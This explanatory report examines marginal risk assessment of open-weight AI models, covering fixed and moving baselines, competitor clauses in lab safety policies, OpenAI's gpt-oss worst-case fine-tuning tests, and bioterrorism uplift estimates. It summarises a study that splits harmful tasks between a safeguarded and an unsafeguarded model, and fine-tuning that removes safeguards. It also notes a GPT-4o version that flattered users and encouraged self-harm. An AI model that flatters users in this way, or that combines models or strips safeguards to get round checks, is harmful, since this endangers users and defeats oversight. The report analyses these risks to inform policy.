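# Cumulative, Aggregate and Tail Risks in the Marginal Assessment of Open AI Models

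## What does a marginal risk assessment measure?

A marginal risk assessment estimates how much harm releasing an AI model would add to the harm people can already do with existing models and tools. Researchers, developers and governments use such assessments mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. The approach spread in 2024, when a US government agency relied on it in advising against limits on open weights. Critics say it undercounts harm that builds up over many releases, harm that is small per user but multiplied over many users, and harm from rare catastrophes.

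### Open-weight and closed models

People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a host, such as a chat application, so the developer can filter requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "open-weight" is a looser term than "open source" because most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private.

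Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open-weight models apart. Access is wide, since a developer can attach conditions to a download but can hardly enforce them. Cost and skill still keep some people out. The largest models need substantial hardware and expertise, and for that reason Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. They add that one such group can strip a model of its safeguards and republish it for everybody else. (Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.)

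Users can also modify the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. This can adapt the model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo its safety training. Users can run the model on their own machines, which lets hospitals keep patient records in house and fraudsters work unobserved.

Developers cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not roll back in this way. Monitoring is also weak because developers do not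 see what people do with their copies, although companies that host open models for customers know which models they are running.

Closed models also carry risk, because people get past their safeguards with carefully written prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell.

### Marginal risk, total risk and the baseline

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Total risk is all the risk society faces from a threat, whatever its sources. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, which is the situation the analyst uses for comparison.

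An example with invented numbers shows how the three terms relate. Suppose that a country would suffer 1,000 successful email frauds a year without language models, that existing models have raised the number to 1,150, and that a new open-weight model would raise it to 1,200. Total risk after the release is 1,200 frauds a year. The marginal risk of the release is 50 frauds a year if the baseline is the world just before it. If the baseline is a world without language models, the difference is 200, which includes the 150 frauds added by earlier models. Both figures are correct, so the result means little unless the analyst states the baseline.

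Developers do not agree on a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find several in use or under discussion: human performance on a task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A baseline may stay fixed at one date or move up with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this choice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk over the baseline in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

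### The six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. They based their framework on threat modelling, a practice in computer security. An analyst applies the framework to one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the way it would happen and the people who would attempt it, since a lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
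2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical (spam filters) or legal (criminal penalties).
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A flood of synthetic abuse images that overwhelms the police is an addition.
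5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argued that those six studies could not, on their own, establish that open models had increased the risk to society, but they did not call the studies wrong.

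They then worked through two cases themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, in which software finds exploitable flaws in other software. Attackers had long had tools for this, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw did not expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. They doubted that the provider of a closed model could do much better at stopping such users, since a request to find a flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Language models were already helping defenders, for example by extending the reach of a popular fuzzing tool. They judged the marginal risk to be low, on the stated assumptions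 that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery in the form of altered sexual images of real people. This harm also predates open models: people had used Photoshop for it, and later a Telegram bot that produced over 100,000 such images. But open image models let people fine-tune a version to depict a specific person, which a non-expert could then use with little effort. Closed developers could enforce restrictions that users of open models easily evaded, and there were already real victims. Defence looked hard because the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so stopping their spread was not feasible. Platforms could still act against specially tailored versions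 and against the images themselves.

These verdicts are from February 2024, and the first, on vulnerability detection, is more dated than the second, on imagery. By July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities among the dangers of open weights, in the *Public Safety* chapter of its report on the subject. Open models have also moved much closer to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. When the Chinese company Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.3, it cited dual-use risks, gave access first to vetted security partners, and published the weights last, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote. None of this measures the marginal risk of vulnerability detection today, but anyone relying on the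 low verdict needs to recheck its assumptions. On imagery, later evidence supports the original finding. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Why the approach caught on

Added risk is easier to measure than total risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and that there is little evidence from which to derive an absolute probability, but an analyst can often say that one situation is riskier than another. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *MARIA* for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. These organisations often cannot measure either one's error rate, because the true outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or remain unknown, but they can still compare the two.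 Similarly, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

Comparison with a baseline also keeps people from blaming a model for providing information that a web search already provides. Early warnings about biological weapons often relied on the finding that a language model could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, and cited two studies in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over internet access alone. That evidence also dates from early 2024, and by 2025 several developers were warning that their models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

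Marginal assessment also appeals to governments because restricting open weights can at best remove the harm that open weights add. NTIA defined marginal risks as those that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies, and weighed marginal benefits alongside them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights. The method has since become a way of deciding how much scrutiny a model needs. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier, and would apply lighter checks to models well below it. They concede that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

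### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues state several limits of their framework. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it does not account for what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, so it cannot settle a release decision alone. It covers known risks but not "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet understood. It can show that a developer, a social media platform and a model-sharing site ought to act together, but it cannot make them do so. It also excludes accidents, because its definition concerns intentional misuse.

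A footnote excludes AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves escape human control, as speculative. Marginal assessment is also technically difficult to apply to such cases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends the marginal approach where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and separates these cases from dangers that AI would create. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios of lost control have no baseline in the ordinary sense. If the risk without AI is zero, the risk that AI adds is the total risk, so the comparison doesn't simplify the assessment. Tse and colleagues also exclude loss of control from their framework, but because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than closed deployment does.

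### Expected harm and three objections

The criticisms of marginal analysis are easier to tell apart with the idea of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for tracking AI risk over time, defines AI risk itself in this way, as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. For a threat that consists of many separate attempts, the harm that a release adds is roughly:

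added expected harm = attempts × change in success probability × severity

The middle term is the uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a fraud 10,000 times a year, that a model raises their success rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The model then adds ten successful frauds and $500,000 of expected harm a year.

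One objection is that the formula describes a single model, so it does not measure how risk accumulates across releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk even when the marginal risk of every release looks acceptable.

A small uplift per person can add up across many people. A study with a few dozen participants would probably miss an uplift of a tenth of a percentage point. How much that uplift matters depends on the number of attempts, which such a study does not measure.

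The remaining objection is about the size of the worst outcomes. Severity in the formula is an average, which a few extreme events can dominate. If 999 of 1,000 successful attacks harm one person each and the other harms a million, an analyst who looks only at typical attacks would estimate one victim per attack. The actual average is about 1,001, nearly all of it from the worst case.

The definition of marginal risk allows an assessment to count attempts and severity in full. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did so for the threat of a lone attacker who starts an epidemic. His model combines the number of people who might have the necessary skills, the shares who would try and would succeed, the chance that an outbreak spreads, and the likely deaths. It also lets the number of attempts change, which the short formula above holds fixed. He estimates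 that if future AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took further precautions, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the 14,000 figure. The difference of 12,000 expected deaths a year is a marginal risk that already includes the number of potential attackers and the scale of a catastrophe.

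The objections about numbers of people and about worst outcomes are largely complaints about practice, aimed at assessments that measure only uplift. The objection about successive releases is harder to answer with better calculations for one model, because the result depends on which earlier models the analyst includes in the baseline. Some critics reject the comparison altogether. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant attacks the "institutionalization" of the concept and the way it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. A milder version of this complaint appears in ordinary safety engineering. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established standards typically start from an explicit method for deciding what level of risk is tolerable. If the total already exceeds that level, even a small addition fails the test, however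 accurately it is measured.

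## Can small increases add up across releases?

Small increases can add up if each assessment uses the previous release as its baseline. Total risk then rises with every model, although no single model adds much. A baseline fixed at one date would show the rise, but several large developers have written comparisons with rivals' models into their safety policies. One reason is that a fixed baseline can require a careful company to hold back a release while its competitors go ahead with theirs.

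### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual probability of some catastrophe is 0.5%, that each new model raises it by 0.1 percentage points, and that a regulator tolerates an increase of up to 0.2 points. With a moving baseline, the regulator compares each model with the risk after the previous release. Every model passes, and after ten releases the annual risk is 1.5%, three times the starting level. With a fixed baseline, the regulator always measures from the original 0.5% and stops the third release, which would bring the total increase to 0.3 points.

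| Release | Annual risk if released | Increase over previous release | Increase over fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.1 points (pass) | 0.1 points (pass) |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.1 points (pass) | 0.2 points (pass) |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.1 points (pass) | 0.3 points (fail) |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.1 points (pass) | 1.0 points (fail) |

If the risk starts at R and each release adds d, the risk after n releases is R + n × d. An assessment against a fixed baseline checks whether the total increase, n × d, is within the limit. An assessment against a moving baseline checks only whether d is within the limit, regardless of the number of releases, so it puts no ceiling on the total risk.

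Smaller steps make the problem worse. A model that added 0.6 points at once would fail, but a developer could add the same amount through six intermediate versions that each added 0.1. This can happen unintentionally, because developers update their models often. Having more developers has a similar effect. If five companies each release two such models a year, the risk reaches 1.5% within a year, and each company can truthfully report that it added only 0.2 points.

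A fixed baseline also fails if each company counts only its own models. Five companies could each add the full 0.2 points, and the total would rise by one point. To keep the total increase within 0.2, someone has to count all models released by anyone since the baseline date, which is the idea behind a shared risk budget.

How the regulator states the limit also matters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. Growth is linear in the example above, but it becomes exponential if the limit is a percentage of the current risk, because each increase then enlarges the next allowance. Ten releases that each add 20% to the current risk would take it from 0.5% to about 3.1%. Stating increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends, slows the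 growth but does not stop it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but rejects the comparison as a condition for releasing open weights, calling it a slippery slope.

Michael Chen and Jide Alaga named the two kinds of baseline in 2025, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rises as developers release more such models. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate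 risk before it becomes unacceptable.

Their argument concerns what the policies permit. Neither it nor the similar warning about compounding increases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a measurement of total risk. Whether the increases add up depends on the threat. The example's constant increase of 0.1 points assumes that every model gives attackers something new and that defences don't improve. If hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers improved their defences enough to remove 0.1 points between releases, total risk would stay at 0.5% however many models appeared. An analyst who looks only at the latest increase can't tell whether total risk is growing or staying level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes this point about shifting baselines, warning that total risk may grow across the industry undetected.

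The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, called this problem "risk creep" in a June 2025 report on risk thresholds. The Forum also set out arguments against a fixed baseline. A company that keeps to one may fall behind if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to keep to it without common standards. A baseline fixed in 2023 also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. At the time, Anthropic used both a fixed baseline and a comparison with other developers. It measured a model's risk before safeguards relative to 2023, but allowed itself to consider other developers when deciding which safeguards to require. This at least separates how dangerous a model is from what one company can usefully do about it.

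### The competitor clauses

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had one. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, found that at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft considers how much uplift a model provides beyond the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon's wording is vaguer and may not cover rival models.

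The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the situation and judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

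This version was still in use in September 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But on 1 September, OpenAI classified its Astra model under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it said that adopting its own protocols might depend on others adopting similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025. The September version still lets it lower security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security, because "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited". It may also lower security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

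Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test exempts any model if another is equally dangerous. If two companies released such models on the same day, either model could enable the scenario without the other, so neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

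Anthropic has changed its policy the most. The May 2025 version said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The clause also applied if a rival was only about to pass the threshold, so the baseline could include a model that did not exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned in 2024 that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

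In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The original had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had said it might drop key commitments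 if rivals did not make similar ones.

The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps the marginal argument but attaches conditions to it. If the company judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires it to explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
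- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it sees in continuing;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited.

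These duties make it harder for total risk to rise unnoticed, but they set no limit on it. Anthropic does commit to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes no commitment to delay when competitors are close behind and careless, which is when a moving baseline rises fastest.

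### When do weaker safeguards add no risk?

The reasoning behind the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses is plausible. If criminals can already use an equally capable model that has no safeguards, one company's strict safeguards may protect very few people. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for a company to match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable.

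Attackers must know about the rival's model and what it can do. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, since some attackers will use the best-known model. Attackers must also be able to switch to the rival's model easily. They usually can, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can require hardware and technical skill. Finally, the two models must not complement each other. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can use both.

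Marginal risk depends partly on whether people know about a model and can get it to run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want a model's help with a type of fraud. Of these, 700 already use an open-weight model that provides it, and the other 300 have not heard of it or cannot get it to run. A more famous company then offers an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, and 150 of the 300 start using it. The number of fraudsters with AI help rises 21%, from 700 to 850. A test that compared only the two models' capabilities would have found no marginal risk.

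In *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested complementarity experimentally by splitting harmful tasks into parts. A capable model with strong safeguards handled the parts that were difficult but harmless on their own, and a weaker model with few safeguards handled the parts that were harmful but easy. The combination succeeded much more often than either model alone, on tasks that included writing insecure code and manipulative social media posts. Today's models are far stronger, so the success rates are out of date, but an evaluator who tests each model separately can still pass both and miss what they can do together.

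Combinations of models also complicate the choice of baseline. Suppose two models would each add 0.1 points of risk alone but 0.4 points together. Testing the newer model by itself against 2023 technology gives an increase of 0.1. To find the other 0.3, the evaluator has to give the test attacker every model already on the market, as a moving baseline would. So an assessment needs to give the attacker current models but measure the increase from a fixed date.

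The defence is weaker still for harms that don't involve deliberate misuse. Some chatbots give bad medical advice or respond dangerously to suicidal users, and the harm grows with the number of people exposed. A second company that lowers its safeguards exposes its own customers, regardless of the risks the first company's customers already face. The risk of losing control over AI systems adds up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model like it roughly doubles the chance. If ten such models were independent, the chance of at least one event would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

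A company would also have trouble checking that the conditions hold. It would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not raise total risk. In May 2025 Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Rivals' models are harder to judge, partly because companies keep some safeguards confidential. After pausing training of its most capable models in September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It is hard to see how a company in that position could "rigorously confirm" that a closed rival's safeguards are weaker. An open-weight rival's model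 is easier to judge because anyone can download and test it.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode even if every company's assessment were correct. In a race to the bottom, one developer abandons its safeguards and competitors lower theirs to keep up, so the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for everyone. In what they call the "boiling frog" scenario, many companies each make a small concession that is defensible on its own, and nobody tracks the total. The race would be sudden and visible, and a public announcement of the kind OpenAI promises would help outsiders spot it. Announcements would help less against gradual erosion, because each one would describe a change that looks harmless.

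Neither path is inevitable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. This is one company's response to its own accident, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor were about to overtake it. But it shows that a competitor clause doesn't commit a company to using it.

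### The gpt-oss assessment

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how a comparison with other models can influence a decision about open weights. Because users could retrain the model, OpenAI tried to estimate the most dangerous version that somebody else might make. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, calls the method "malicious fine-tuning". The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it web access and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into systems.

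They then evaluated the retrained versions and other models for severe risks. The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both fields. The researchers found that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

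The comparison with o3 works much like a fixed baseline, because OpenAI defined the High level before the release and that level does not rise when other companies publish models. If the worst version of gpt-oss is weaker than o3, which is below High, then gpt-oss is presumably below High too, provided that the evaluations measure the right abilities. OpenAI therefore did not need its competitor clause. However, the comparison covers capability rather than risk. OpenAI could monitor and ban o3's users but not those of gpt-oss, so an open-weight model would have to be weaker than o3 to pose the same danger.

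The comparison with other open-weight models uses a moving baseline. It allowed for a possible small increase in biological capability, and gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer on the day it was released. If ten developers in turn published models that "marginally" increased biological capabilities, each could make the same argument. The High level would stop the sequence, as long as developers apply it to open-weight models and do not relax it because a rival has crossed it first.

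Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise the assessment for relying on a moving target and on OpenAI's internal rules, without external oversight. The first criticism applies more to the comparison with open-weight models than to the comparison with o3. Özcan and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. This is a problem for any developer that uses the latest open models as a baseline, because nobody may have published those models' worst-case risk. The paper also mentions hundreds of gpt-oss versions with their safeguards removed, which suggests that OpenAI was right to test a modified model.

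### If an equal model is already public

The argument for a moving baseline is strongest when a new model exactly duplicates an existing one. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities, withholding the second prevents little misuse and denies legitimate users any benefits it would have offered. The argument is stronger still when the existing model has open weights, because its developer can't withdraw it. Williams and colleagues find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already study may add relatively little risk, although those laboratories work under strict regulation. But they find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

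The arithmetic supports the defence for true duplicates, since ten releases that each add nothing leave the risk in the opening example at 0.5%. But it is hard to tell a duplicate from a slight improvement. If an evaluation cannot detect a difference of 0.1 points, it will classify ten successive increases of 0.1 points as ten duplicates. Developers could catch this drift by also comparing each new model with the same old reference model, because the accumulated difference would eventually become large enough to measure.

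The existing model must also have been released already, in a form that cannot be withdrawn. A competitor's closed model with poor safeguards is a weaker justification for releasing open weights, because the competitor may fix the safeguards while the open weights will stay in circulation. A model that a competitor is expected to release is weaker still, since the competitor may also be waiting for another developer to release first. The new release must also not reach many people who were not using the existing model, and it is doubtful that a developer as well known as OpenAI could meet this condition. Even if all these conditions hold, they settle only how much harm the release adds, not whether the developer is responsible for its share of a harm that others also enable.

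OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far safeguards can fall. If other companies followed the same rule, none would fall below the first rival's level of protection, though all could end up just above it. If the rival's model is open-weight, that level is very low because users can remove the safeguards, so almost any filter on a closed service would count as more protective. The promise then adds little, and the main constraint is the requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase.

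The same promise is much harder to keep for an open-weight release. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of a High-capability model because a rival had already done so, it would need safeguards that withstand retraining better than the rival's, and ordinary refusals would not be enough. Read strictly, the clause gives OpenAI considerable room to loosen a closed service after a rival's open release, but very little to release open weights itself.

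## How does a small uplift per attacker become a large expected harm?

A small uplift per attacker becomes a large expected harm when many people try, or when a single success is disastrous. Fraud is an example of the first case, because fraudsters make an enormous number of attempts. Very few people appear to try to start an epidemic, so estimates of the harm that AI would add there are large only because one success could kill millions. Those estimates depend on guesses about how many people would try, and on whether a model would help novices complete the laboratory work as well as the planning.

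### The number of attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people attempt an attack in a year and that each has a 0.01% chance of success. A model then raises that chance to 0.02%. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success, so it rises from one to two. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

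Here p is each person's chance of success and N is the number of people who try. The chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 86%. If only ten people try, the same uplift adds 0.001 expected successes a year, or an average of one extra success every thousand years.

| Attempts a year | Expected successes, without and with the model | Chance of at least one success, without and with the model |
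|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.1% and 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 9.5% and 18% |
| 10,000 | 1 and 2 | 63% and 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 and 200 | almost 100% in both cases |

For a common crime, the added harm is the extra hundred successes in the bottom row. The chance of at least one success is a poor measure of that harm because it is close to 100% with or without the model. For a very rare attack, that chance is nearly equal to the expected number of successes.

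A small uplift can add a large expected harm even when few people attempt an attack, if the attack is severe enough. If ten people a year attempt a fraud that costs each victim $50,000, the uplift adds $50 to expected annual losses. The same uplift adds 1,000 expected deaths a year if the ten people instead attempt an attack that would kill a million.

An experiment is very unlikely to detect this uplift. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to distinguish a 0.01% success rate from a 0.02% one by the usual statistical standards. Analysts therefore have to estimate such small probabilities from separate evidence about each step of an attack.

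### How many people would try?

Fraud and cybercrime belong near the bottom of the table. One offender can send thousands of messages or probe thousands of computers, and a failed attempt costs almost nothing. The total number of attempts is uncertain because victims mostly report the ones that worked, but it is large enough for an uplift of a hundredth of a percentage point to matter. A model can also increase the number of attempts because it writes messages faster than a person. If attempts in the opening example also rise from 10,000 to 15,000, expected successes go from one to three, and the third comes entirely from the additional attempts.

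Attempts at mass-casualty biological attacks are rare in the public record, and no terrorist has yet caused a large epidemic. Righetti, who modelled the threat of a lone attacker starting an epidemic, cites a count of 14 twentieth-century cases in which terrorists took an interest in biological weapons. They obtained an agent in eight of those cases. He also cites a database with 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A colleague who reviewed past cases for him judged that about two involved science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic disease if they could have made one.

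A shortage of skill only partly explains why attacks are extremely rare. The United States trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk*. By Righetti's estimate, about 89,000 people worldwide could already make a known virus and get past the practical obstacles to using it, but hardly any of them want to.

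He estimates that each year 0.3 per million laboratory biologists with doctorates would spend at least a month on such a project, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million other people. If these rates hold across each whole group, about 2.6 people a year try worldwide, and nearly all of them fail. The range is wide, running from 0.03 to 3 per million for the biologists, and some forecasters he surveyed gave far higher figures.

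The public record probably omits many attempts because police do not publicise every plot and some people abandon their plans before anyone notices. Righetti cites ricin, a poison that does not spread between people. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If attempts at epidemic terrorism were undercounted to the same degree, the estimates of harm would rise about thirtyfold.

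Models could also lead more people to attempt attacks. Somebody who believes a project will take three months and has a 20% chance of working is more likely to start it than somebody who expects a year's work and a 1% chance. News coverage of an early AI-assisted attack could also inspire imitators, as coverage of mass shootings seems to do. But COVID-19 showed how much harm a virus could do, and it apparently did not make biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Lone attackers may react differently from organisations, but nobody has good evidence on how they would respond to a more helpful model.

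### Estimates for biological attacks

Righetti's model makes the multiplication explicit, and the table gives his inputs for three groups of potential attackers. He treats practical obstacles, such as the need to avoid detection, separately from the laboratory work. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for his scenario in which AI coaches attackers through both the laboratory work and the planning.

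| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

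Multiplying down each column and adding the groups gives an annual chance of about 0.8% that somebody makes and releases a virus now, and 5.7% with AI coaching. Righetti assumes that one release in five starts an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. The annual chance of an epidemic is therefore about 0.16% now and 1.1% with coaching, close to the 0.15% and 1.0% from his full simulations.

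In the table, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the present risk, despite being the smallest group. With AI coaching, science and engineering graduates account for about 60% of the risk, because there are so many of them and their success rate rises elevenfold. Nearly half of the total increase depends on the assumption that AI would double the number of people without doctorates who attempt an attack. Righetti chose the doubling by judgement, and willingness to attack is the weakest input in the model.

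He assumes about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, based on the record of natural epidemics. Direct multiplication gives roughly 4,000 expected deaths a year now and 28,000 with coaching. His published figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are lower because they are medians across many simulations, which a few simulations with enormous death tolls barely affect.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year now and 8,000 with AI coaching. This is only a modest check because the reviewers had already read Righetti's reasoning and estimates. GovAI's web abstract for his report gives different results, with the annual probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, which suggests that such figures shift easily between drafts.

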